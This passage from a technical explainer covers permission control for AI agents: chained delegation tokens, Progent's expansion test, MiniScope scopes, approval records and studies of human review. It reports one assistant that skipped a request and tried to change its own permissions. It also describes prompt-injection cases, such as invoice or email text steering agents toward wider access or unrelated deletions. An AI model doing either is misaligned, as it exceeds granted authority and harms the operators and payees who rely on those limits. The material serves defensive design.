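*Delegation Without Trust*, dated 31 August 2026, examines how popular software handles these chains. Its two researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling agents. They assume that an attacker fully controls every model's output, and ask whether the surrounding software still limits what the agents can do. They list eight requirements, including that each delegation can only narrow access and must be traceable to a person's grant, that a token works only for the agent that received it, and that components outside the model make the decisions.

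LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three frameworks for building agents, met none of the eight by default. The researchers ran a scripted agent on LangGraph and inspected the code of the other two. The finding is consistent with Mellafe Zuvic's audit, which also covered LangGraph. The Model Context Protocol's July revision did better on paper because of its short-lived tokens and its limits on which server may accept them, but it had no way to narrow authority from one agent to the next. The protocol's ratings need some caution because two tables in the paper are inconsistent on whether it partly provides key rotation, revocation and an audit record.

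The researchers also compared nine existing standards and found that none met all eight requirements. They then combined several of the techniques in a broker, a program of about 160 lines that issues a new token at every delegation. Each token grants narrower permissions than its parent, expires soon, and works only for the receiving agent's software identity. The broker checks the token on every tool call.

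In 2,000 randomly generated delegations, a compromised sub-agent with an ordinary shared credential could perform all 8,100 actions in a simulated company, compared with an average of 1.5 with the broker. The broker rejected all 200,000 forged tokens and withstood 11 attacks on its design. It took about 2.6 microseconds to make a decision.

The figure of 1.5 reflects how small the researchers made the delegated tasks, so it can't be used to predict how narrow a company's grants would be. The sub-agent's reach depended on its task and not on the size of the company's systems, and that finding does carry over. The tests didn't use a live model, the broker wasn't connected to any of the frameworks, and the researchers haven't released its code. In a further test, as the researchers expected, an attacker who could impersonate the victim's software was able to use its stolen token.

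### Chained tokens in the Agent Identity Protocol

The broker has to issue every new token itself. Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol, or AIP, lets an agent narrow a token without contacting a server. The token is a chain of signed blocks. Whoever starts the task signs the first block, which sets the limits, and each agent that delegates adds a block with limits of its own. For the read-only task, the chain might look like this in simplified form:

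```text
block 0   from the employee's system to the orchestrator
          tools: read_invoices    depth: 2    expires: 30 minutes

block 1   from the orchestrator to the finance sub-agent
          tools: read_invoices    purpose: add up V-104's invoices
```

The sub-agent presents the whole chain with each call. A payment server that requires such a chain refuses the call because the chain doesn't include `make_payment`. If a hijacked orchestrator adds `make_payment` to block 1, the check fails because block 0 doesn't include it. Every delegation must also state a purpose, but the agent declares it itself, so it is useful mainly in a log.

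Prakash made 600 attempts to get past the protocol, 100 of each of six kinds, and it rejected all of them. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six kinds but let through delegations beyond the permitted depth and delegations with no stated purpose, because such tokens have no field for depth or purpose. The result shows that the protocol's checks work as designed, but it doesn't show that the protocol resists every attack.

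AIP added negligible delay. In ten runs with two agents based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, it took 2.35 milliseconds out of about 2.7 seconds. A chain with five delegations was under 2.5 kilobytes. Prakash ran everything on one machine and hasn't tested the protocol under real traffic.

He acknowledges that the protocol doesn't stop an agent from misusing any tool within its limits, or a thief from reusing a stolen token until it expires. The first version has no working system for revoking tokens and relies on lifetimes of under an hour. DIF found a similar trade-off across the designs it surveyed. Agents can extend some kinds of chain offline, but every design needs a network connection to learn that a permission has been revoked.

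Prakash recommends the simplest of AIP's three policy formats as the default, which limits the tools, budget, delegation depth and lifetime but not the account. A chain that permits `make_payment` would therefore let the agent pay V-104's invoice to account A-9902. The budget is a fixed ceiling written into each token, and the token doesn't track spending. If an orchestrator with a budget of 1,840 euros gives two sub-agents 1,840 euros each, both tokens are valid, and other software has to track the total.

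### When the first grant is too wide

Let $G_0$ be what the first token permits and $G_1, \ldots, G_n$ what the later ones permit. Attenuation guarantees that

$$G_0 \supseteq G_1 \supseteq \cdots \supseteq G_n.$$

It doesn't guarantee that $G_0$ fits the task. If the employee's system starts the chain with permission to pay any account, the finance sub-agent may end up with the same permission, even though every signature is valid and no agent has exceeded its parent's limits. AgentCap's rule, which requires the action and resource to stay the same and allows the budget and lifetime to do so, has the same limitation.

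The company also cannot rely on the orchestrator to narrow the token. The orchestrator often reads the untrusted documents before it delegates, and text in the invoice can cause it to pass on everything the rule allows. The security of the whole chain therefore depends most on the first token, and the employee's system should set that token's limits before any agent opens the invoice.

A narrow first token brings back the caterer problem. If $G_0$ covers only registered suppliers, no agent further down the chain can add the caterer's account, however good the reason. The finance sub-agent can only report that it lacks permission, and someone with authority over the first grant must decide whether to issue a wider one.

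## Approving a wider scope

The caterer from the trade fair has billed the company 620 euros. Its account, A-3056, isn't in the supplier register, so the enforcement point refuses the payment. Someone could permit this one payment, let the agent pay all the trade fair's suppliers until it has finished the job, or add the caterer to the register. All three would get the bill paid, but they would leave the agent with very different permissions.

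### One payment, one task or a new rule

| | One-time exception | Grant for the rest of the task | Lasting change of policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Pay A-3056 620 euros | Pay the trade fair's suppliers, up to 5,000 euros in total | Add A-3056 to the register |
| Who may approve it | An employee with authority to approve new payees | The person responsible for the task, within limits the operator set beforehand | The operator, after its usual checks on a new supplier |
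| How long it lasts | Until the agent uses it or a short deadline passes | Until the task ends or a deadline passes | Until the operator removes it |
| How to revoke it | Cancel it before the agent uses it | End the grant, so that the next call fails | Remove the entry from every copy of the policy |

Some tools already offer a similar choice. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, notes that the coding agents Copilot CLI and Codex distinguish one-off approvals from those that last for a session or longer. But a session is a poor substitute for a task, because an employee may keep one conversation open all day and use it for several tasks.

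An approval also shouldn't override a rule that the approver has no authority to change. In Progent, a call that the operator's generic policy forbids stays forbidden whatever anyone adds to the task's policy. If the operator has forbidden payments outside the register, the payment stays blocked even if an employee approves A-3056 for this task, and the request has to go to whoever maintains the generic policy. This can delay an urgent payment to the caterer, but otherwise any employee could override the company's rule.

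*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes giving an agent a small baseline of permissions and letting it temporarily obtain more within limits that its owner sets in advance. A temporary permission ends when its lease expires, when the agent gives it back or when the budget runs out. Requests use more of the budget if they confer more power or if the agent keeps making them. If the agent keeps needing the same extra permission, the system suggests a change to the baseline, which only the owner can approve. The scheme has not yet been tested in experiments.

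The price also rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination of permissions. For example, an organisation might forbid any session from combining untrusted input, sensitive data and the ability to change things or communicate externally. With $k$ of these three properties, the multiplier on the price is

$$s = \frac{1}{1 - k/3},$$

which is 1.5 for one property and 3 for two. The system refuses the third at any price. The properties stay with the session even after a permission expires, because the model still has whatever it read. Under this rule, an agent that had read the caterer's invoice and confidential supplier records could not get permission to pay anyone in the same session. The company would have to split reading and paying between sessions.

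Revoking a permission prevents further use, but it can't undo a file read or a payment that has already happened. Expiry still matters because an attacker can use a permission that nobody needs any more. *CreepScope* (2026) treats authorising each call correctly and removing authority after use as separate properties, so a system can do well at the first and still accumulate permissions.

### Progent's test for an expansion

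When a model proposes new rules during a task, Progent has to determine whether they need approval. For a policy $P$, Shi and colleagues define $A(P)$ as the set of all tool calls that it allows. A new policy $P'$ is a narrowing if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P),$$

and Progent applies it automatically. Any other change is an expansion, meaning that the new policy allows at least one call that the old one refused, and it waits for approval.

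Progent makes this comparison with an SMT solver, a program that checks whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver searches for a call that the new rules allow and the old rules refuse. If it finds that none exists, the change is a narrowing. Text in an invoice may influence which rules the model proposes, but the invoice is not an input to the solver.

Suppose the task's policy permits payments to V-104 and V-233, so the permitted accounts are A-7731 and A-4420. The test gives these results for three possible updates.

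| Proposed set of accounts | New accounts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| {A-7731} | None | Applied automatically |
| {A-7731, A-4420, A-3056} | A-3056 | Waits for approval |
| {A-7731, A-3056} | A-3056 | Waits for approval |

The last update removes V-233 and adds the caterer, so the number of permitted accounts stays the same. It still fails the test because the caterer's account, A-3056, wasn't in the old set. This matters because an attacker could benefit from replacing A-7731 with A-9902, which also leaves the number unchanged. Early on, the paper loosely describes an expansion as a "strictly larger" set of calls, and a developer who only compared the number of accounts would allow that replacement. The paper's formal definition and algorithm both catch it.

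Progent's published algorithm accepts or holds an update as a whole. If the approver rejects the third update, V-233's account apparently stays on the list even though the task no longer needs it. An operator could avoid this by splitting the update. The enforcement point would immediately apply

$$A(P) \cap A(P') = \{\text{A-7731}\},$$

which is always a narrowing, and ask the approver only about

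$$A(P') \setminus A(P) = \{\text{A-3056}\}.$$

The approver would then see one new account instead of two lists to compare.

Between approved expansions, the sets of permitted calls can only stay the same or shrink:

$$A(P^{(0)}) \supseteq A(P^{(1)}) \supseteq A(P^{(2)}) \supseteq \cdots$$

Shi and colleagues call this guarantee *monotonic confinement*. It depends on the approver telling good expansions from bad ones. Progent's approver can be a person, a setting that either accepts all expansions or rejects them all, or a list of tools whose expansions need no confirmation. If the setting accepts all expansions, the guarantee technically holds but provides no protection, because every expansion counts as approved. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that users who approve the wrong expansions can give an agent more access than it needs.

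The guarantee also doesn't stop an attacker from removing permissions. If text in a tool result leads the model to propose a policy without A-7731, Progent will apply it, and V-104 won't get paid. Restoring the account would then count as an expansion and require approval.

In the AgentDojo experiments, only 6% of policy updates were expansions. The operator's policy in those tests already let the agent use non-sensitive tools that only read data, so an operator who restricted reading as well would probably get more approval requests. The figure is also a share of updates, so it doesn't measure how many requests a person would receive in a day.

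### How MiniScope groups permissions

Progent's questions can be as narrow as a single account. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, December 2025) uses broader questions so that users have fewer to answer. It groups tool calls by the OAuth scopes that services already define. For example, Gmail's 79 methods fall under 10 scopes. If one scope permits everything that another does and more, MiniScope places it higher in a hierarchy and treats it as more sensitive.

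The agent first submits a plan of the calls it wants to make. MiniScope then looks for the least powerful set of scopes that covers the plan. Let $x_v$ be 1 if it selects scope $v$ and 0 otherwise, let $\mathrm{cost}(v)$ be the number of methods that the scope permits, and let $C_i$ be the scopes that permit call $i$. MiniScope minimises

$$\sum_v \mathrm{cost}(v)\,x_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{v \in C_i} x_v \ge 1 \text{ for every call } i.$$

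Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately can grant more access than the calls need. Suppose one call works with either scope *a*, which permits 5 methods, or scope *b*, which permits 8, while a second call works only with *b*. Picking separately gives the agent both scopes, whose method counts add up to 13, although *b* alone would cover both calls with 8. In Google Calendar, 24 of 37 methods work with more than one branch of the hierarchy.

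If the user has already granted the necessary scopes, MiniScope does not prompt them. Otherwise, it shows the missing scopes with the service's own descriptions and offers four options: allow once, allow for this session, always allow, or don't allow. Session permissions expire when the session ends, and the user can withdraw permanent ones in the settings, as on a phone. MiniScope also checks every call against the granted scopes and keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent.

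In one of the paper's examples, a user who has granted an agent read-only access asks it to reply to an email. The email contains an instruction to delete it after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope requests permission to send and delete messages. The user can notice that the deletion is unrelated to the request and refuse. But sending is part of the request, and the example ends with the whole task aborted. A user who wants the reply sent therefore has a reason to grant the deletion permission too.

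Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on synthetic requests for ten real applications. It made tasks take 1% to 6% longer. Language models asked to choose the scopes instead did much worse. The best commercial models found the minimal set for only 70% to 83% of requests, and open models for 20% to 34%. The researchers also used their method to examine connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for instance, had permission for 50 methods but needed only 32.

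MiniScope simulated three months of Gmail requests to estimate the burden on users. Depending on the kind of user, 18% to 60% of requests led to a question. A user simulated by a language model answered a quarter as many questions as under a system that asked about each method separately. No real people took part, and MiniScope assumes that users answer correctly, so these figures don't measure how well people decide.

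An OAuth scope usually doesn't specify the recipient, so permission to make payments would include payments to A-9902. Zhu and colleagues say that MiniScope doesn't protect against misuse within a granted scope. They suggest combining it with checks on arguments, but warn that detailed questions could make users approve everything without reading. For the company's payments, the extra detail is worthwhile because each mistake costs money.

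### From a refused payment to an approved one

Agents don't always wait for an approval. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of a company assistant that could file requests for access. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and the deadline was the next day. The assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permission itself, although nobody had attacked it. The article's author, Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for companies, uses the incident to argue for keeping the agent's part of the process very small. He gives no measurements, but his procedure adapts well to the caterer's bill:

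1. The enforcement point refuses the payment and tells the agent that A-3056 isn't registered.
2. The agent files a request to pay the invoice with the handle `inv_8d40`. It may add a reason, but filing the request doesn't change any permission.
3. An approval service that the agent can't modify looks up the payee, account and amount, and shows them to an employee with authority to approve new payees.
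4. The employee verifies the account with the caterer.
5. The employee confirms the payment through a channel the agent can't operate.
6. The approval service creates a record of exactly what the employee approved.
7. The payment service reads the account and amount from that record, makes the payment and marks the record as used.

The record might look like this:

```json
{
  "approved_by": "employee-212",
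  "agent": "payments-agent",
  "action": "make_payment",
  "invoice": "inv_8d40",
  "payee": "Caterer, trade fair",
  "to_account": "A-3056",
  "amount_eur": 620,
  "screen_shown": "approval-5531",
  "uses": 1,
  "expires": "today, 18:00"
}
```

The approval record doesn't permit a second payment to the caterer or a payment of 621 euros. Just before paying, the payment service should check again that the employee still has the authority to approve the payment and that the invoice record hasn't changed. The approval record can also supply the payment's idempotency key, in case the bank's reply gets lost. The service should mark the approval record as used before it contacts the bank, as Agenra does with its quota deductions, so that two simultaneous attempts can't both succeed.

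The confirmation needs its own channel because many agents can operate a browser. If the agent can open the approval page with the employee's login, a click on the approve button doesn't show that the employee approved. Vuppala considers a signed-in session adequate for routine requests and recommends a passkey or a biometric check for riskier ones. A passkey on the employee's phone would work, provided the agent can't control the phone. The agent also must not be able to write to the approval records or settings, or it could bypass the employee.

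The employee's screen should show where each piece of information came from.

| What the employee sees | Source |
|---|---|
| Caterer for the trade fair, 620 euros | An order signed by a colleague |
| Account A-3056, never paid before | The invoice only |
| "Approved supplier, payment due today" | The agent, unverified |

The agent's summary in the last line may be useful, but it can't be the employee's only evidence, because text in the invoice can influence the summary just as it can influence a declared purpose. An attacker's text in the invoice might lead the agent to report that someone has already confirmed the account by phone, and the employee would then be approving the payment based on the attacker's description.

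Raw technical details aren't much better. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31. The prompts showed commands instead of their effects on the files. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. A payment screen that shows only `inv_8d40` has the same fault.

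The screen can be accurate even if A-3056 doesn't belong to the caterer, so the employee needs to check who owns it through a source that the sender of the invoice doesn't control. According to MeriTalk (2026), Dan Carroll of Dell Federal recommends calling back on a known number, because a familiar voice or a face on a video call may no longer prove who someone is. The employee could take the caterer's number from the signed order rather than the invoice, where a forger could have listed their own number.

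The employee has to make all these checks before the money leaves. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a study of the limits of agents, points out that asking someone about an irreversible action afterwards notifies them but gives them no control over it. If nobody is available, the payment should wait. Similarly, when Claude Code runs without a person present, it refuses calls that need approval unless a rule or an attached program allows them, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*.

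Vuppala suggests three tests to run before a company relies on such a system, and they also apply to payments. If the payment has a proper approval, the caterer should get its money. If the same employee is logged in and the request is just as urgent, but there is no approval, the bank should receive nothing. If the connection fails just after the payment, repeating the request shouldn't pay the caterer twice.

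### How well people review requests

Developers approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Parkinson and colleagues cite an earlier vendor figure of 93%. A high rate isn't necessarily due to carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe. The same developers reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they evidently do read some requests, and a plan gives them more to judge than a single command does.

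Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a prompt for an obviously dangerous command. The testers didn't know what the study was measuring, and nothing dangerous could run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

These testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than people usually are at work. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it used the study to justify replacing most prompts with auto mode, in which a model reviews each action. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, but it relies on a model's judgement rather than a fixed rule. After auto mode refuses three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back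 to asking the user, so a persistent attack could reach a person who has already seen a lot of prompts.

Many users avoid permission prompts. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that weak or missing review by users contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking rather than answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

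People without a software background did better in an August 2026 experiment, but not well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. This table shows how often each group approved the unrequested actions when the assistant asked.

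| Unrequested action | Group asked about everything | Group with its own rules |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 100% |
| Buy a 25-dollar lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| All seven actions | 40% | 67% |

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. Part of the difference in approval rates may be due to who was still answering, since people who had chosen "never" for private information, for example, didn't get the question about messages. But the group with rules also blocked fewer unrequested actions overall, by 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). A third group, which had to approve only the actions a model passed on, fell in between. The study used a single scripted day with nothing at stake, and Yan assigned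 some later recruits only to the group with rules, but it still gives an operator good reason not to treat "ask" as a safe default.

A careful person could have judged the requests in both experiments from the screen, but faults that the screen doesn't show are harder to catch. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced work with hidden defects. They often missed the defects while feeling very confident, because they made only general checks or misread the evidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate. A wrong account number is also a hidden defect, since A-9902 looks as plausible as A-7731. A better screen can show that the account is new,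 but the reviewer needs the phone call to discover the fraud.

Yan suggests that a system could learn from repeated approvals. If a user keeps approving messages to the same person, the system could offer a lasting rule for that recipient and still ask about others. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust. A company can treat repeated approvals as a reason to consider adding the caterer to the register, as long as it still makes its usual checks. If five approvals automatically created a permanent entry, a user could register a forger by carelessly approving five requests.

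### The dispute over constant approval

At a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026, two US officials disagreed about how far people should be involved in an agent's work. Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the chief information officer of Customs and Border Protection, said that a human "has always to be in the loop", MeriTalk reports. Rudolf Rojas, who leads security work at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies, after cutbacks and with limited contract support, could keep a person involved at every step. He wanted agents to do the work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring, and said he wouldn't give an agent his own privileges.

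There is some evidence for Phogat's position. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied website designs that manipulate people, for example into choices they didn't intend. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for these designs when supervising an agent, mostly because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But they paid less attention to the rest of the page, and some missed actions that happened too quickly. In Yan's experiment, the people who had to decide on every action blocked an average of 59.6% of the unrequested ones, more than either of the other groups. A person can also tell the caterer's account from A-9902 by making a phone call, which no check on provenance could do.

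These results come from short sessions. Yan's participants finished in about eleven minutes, and Anthropic's testers got worse as the prompts accumulated. Agency staff who approve agents' actions all day would be more like Anthropic's testers late in the study. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns that reviewers who see every call may miss the one that matters among hundreds. It recommends measuring whether oversight detects problems and leads to good outcomes, rather than counting an approval button as a safeguard. By that standard, constant approval does poorly in long sessions, even if an agency can afford the staff.

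Rojas's alternative works for actions that someone can undo after reading the report, but it would be too late for the payment to A-9902. Monitoring might not raise an alarm either if the payment passed every rule. Phogat is right that a person should decide first on irreversible actions outside the existing rules, but a person doesn't need to approve calls that the rules already cover.

The employee's workload depends on how often the agent needs something new. Suppose the company pays 400 bills and takes on eight new suppliers each month. Requiring approval for every payment would produce 400 requests, nearly all harmless, and the employee would soon stop reading them. If the enforcement point handles payments to registered suppliers and requests approval only for new accounts, the employee gets eight requests and has time to phone each supplier.

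An attacker could provoke dozens of requests, hoping that the employee gets tired and approves one. The approval service can limit how many requests an agent may file and stop the task when the agent reaches the limit. An agent that researches unfamiliar subjects might reach that limit without any attack, because it may need access to new websites many times a day.
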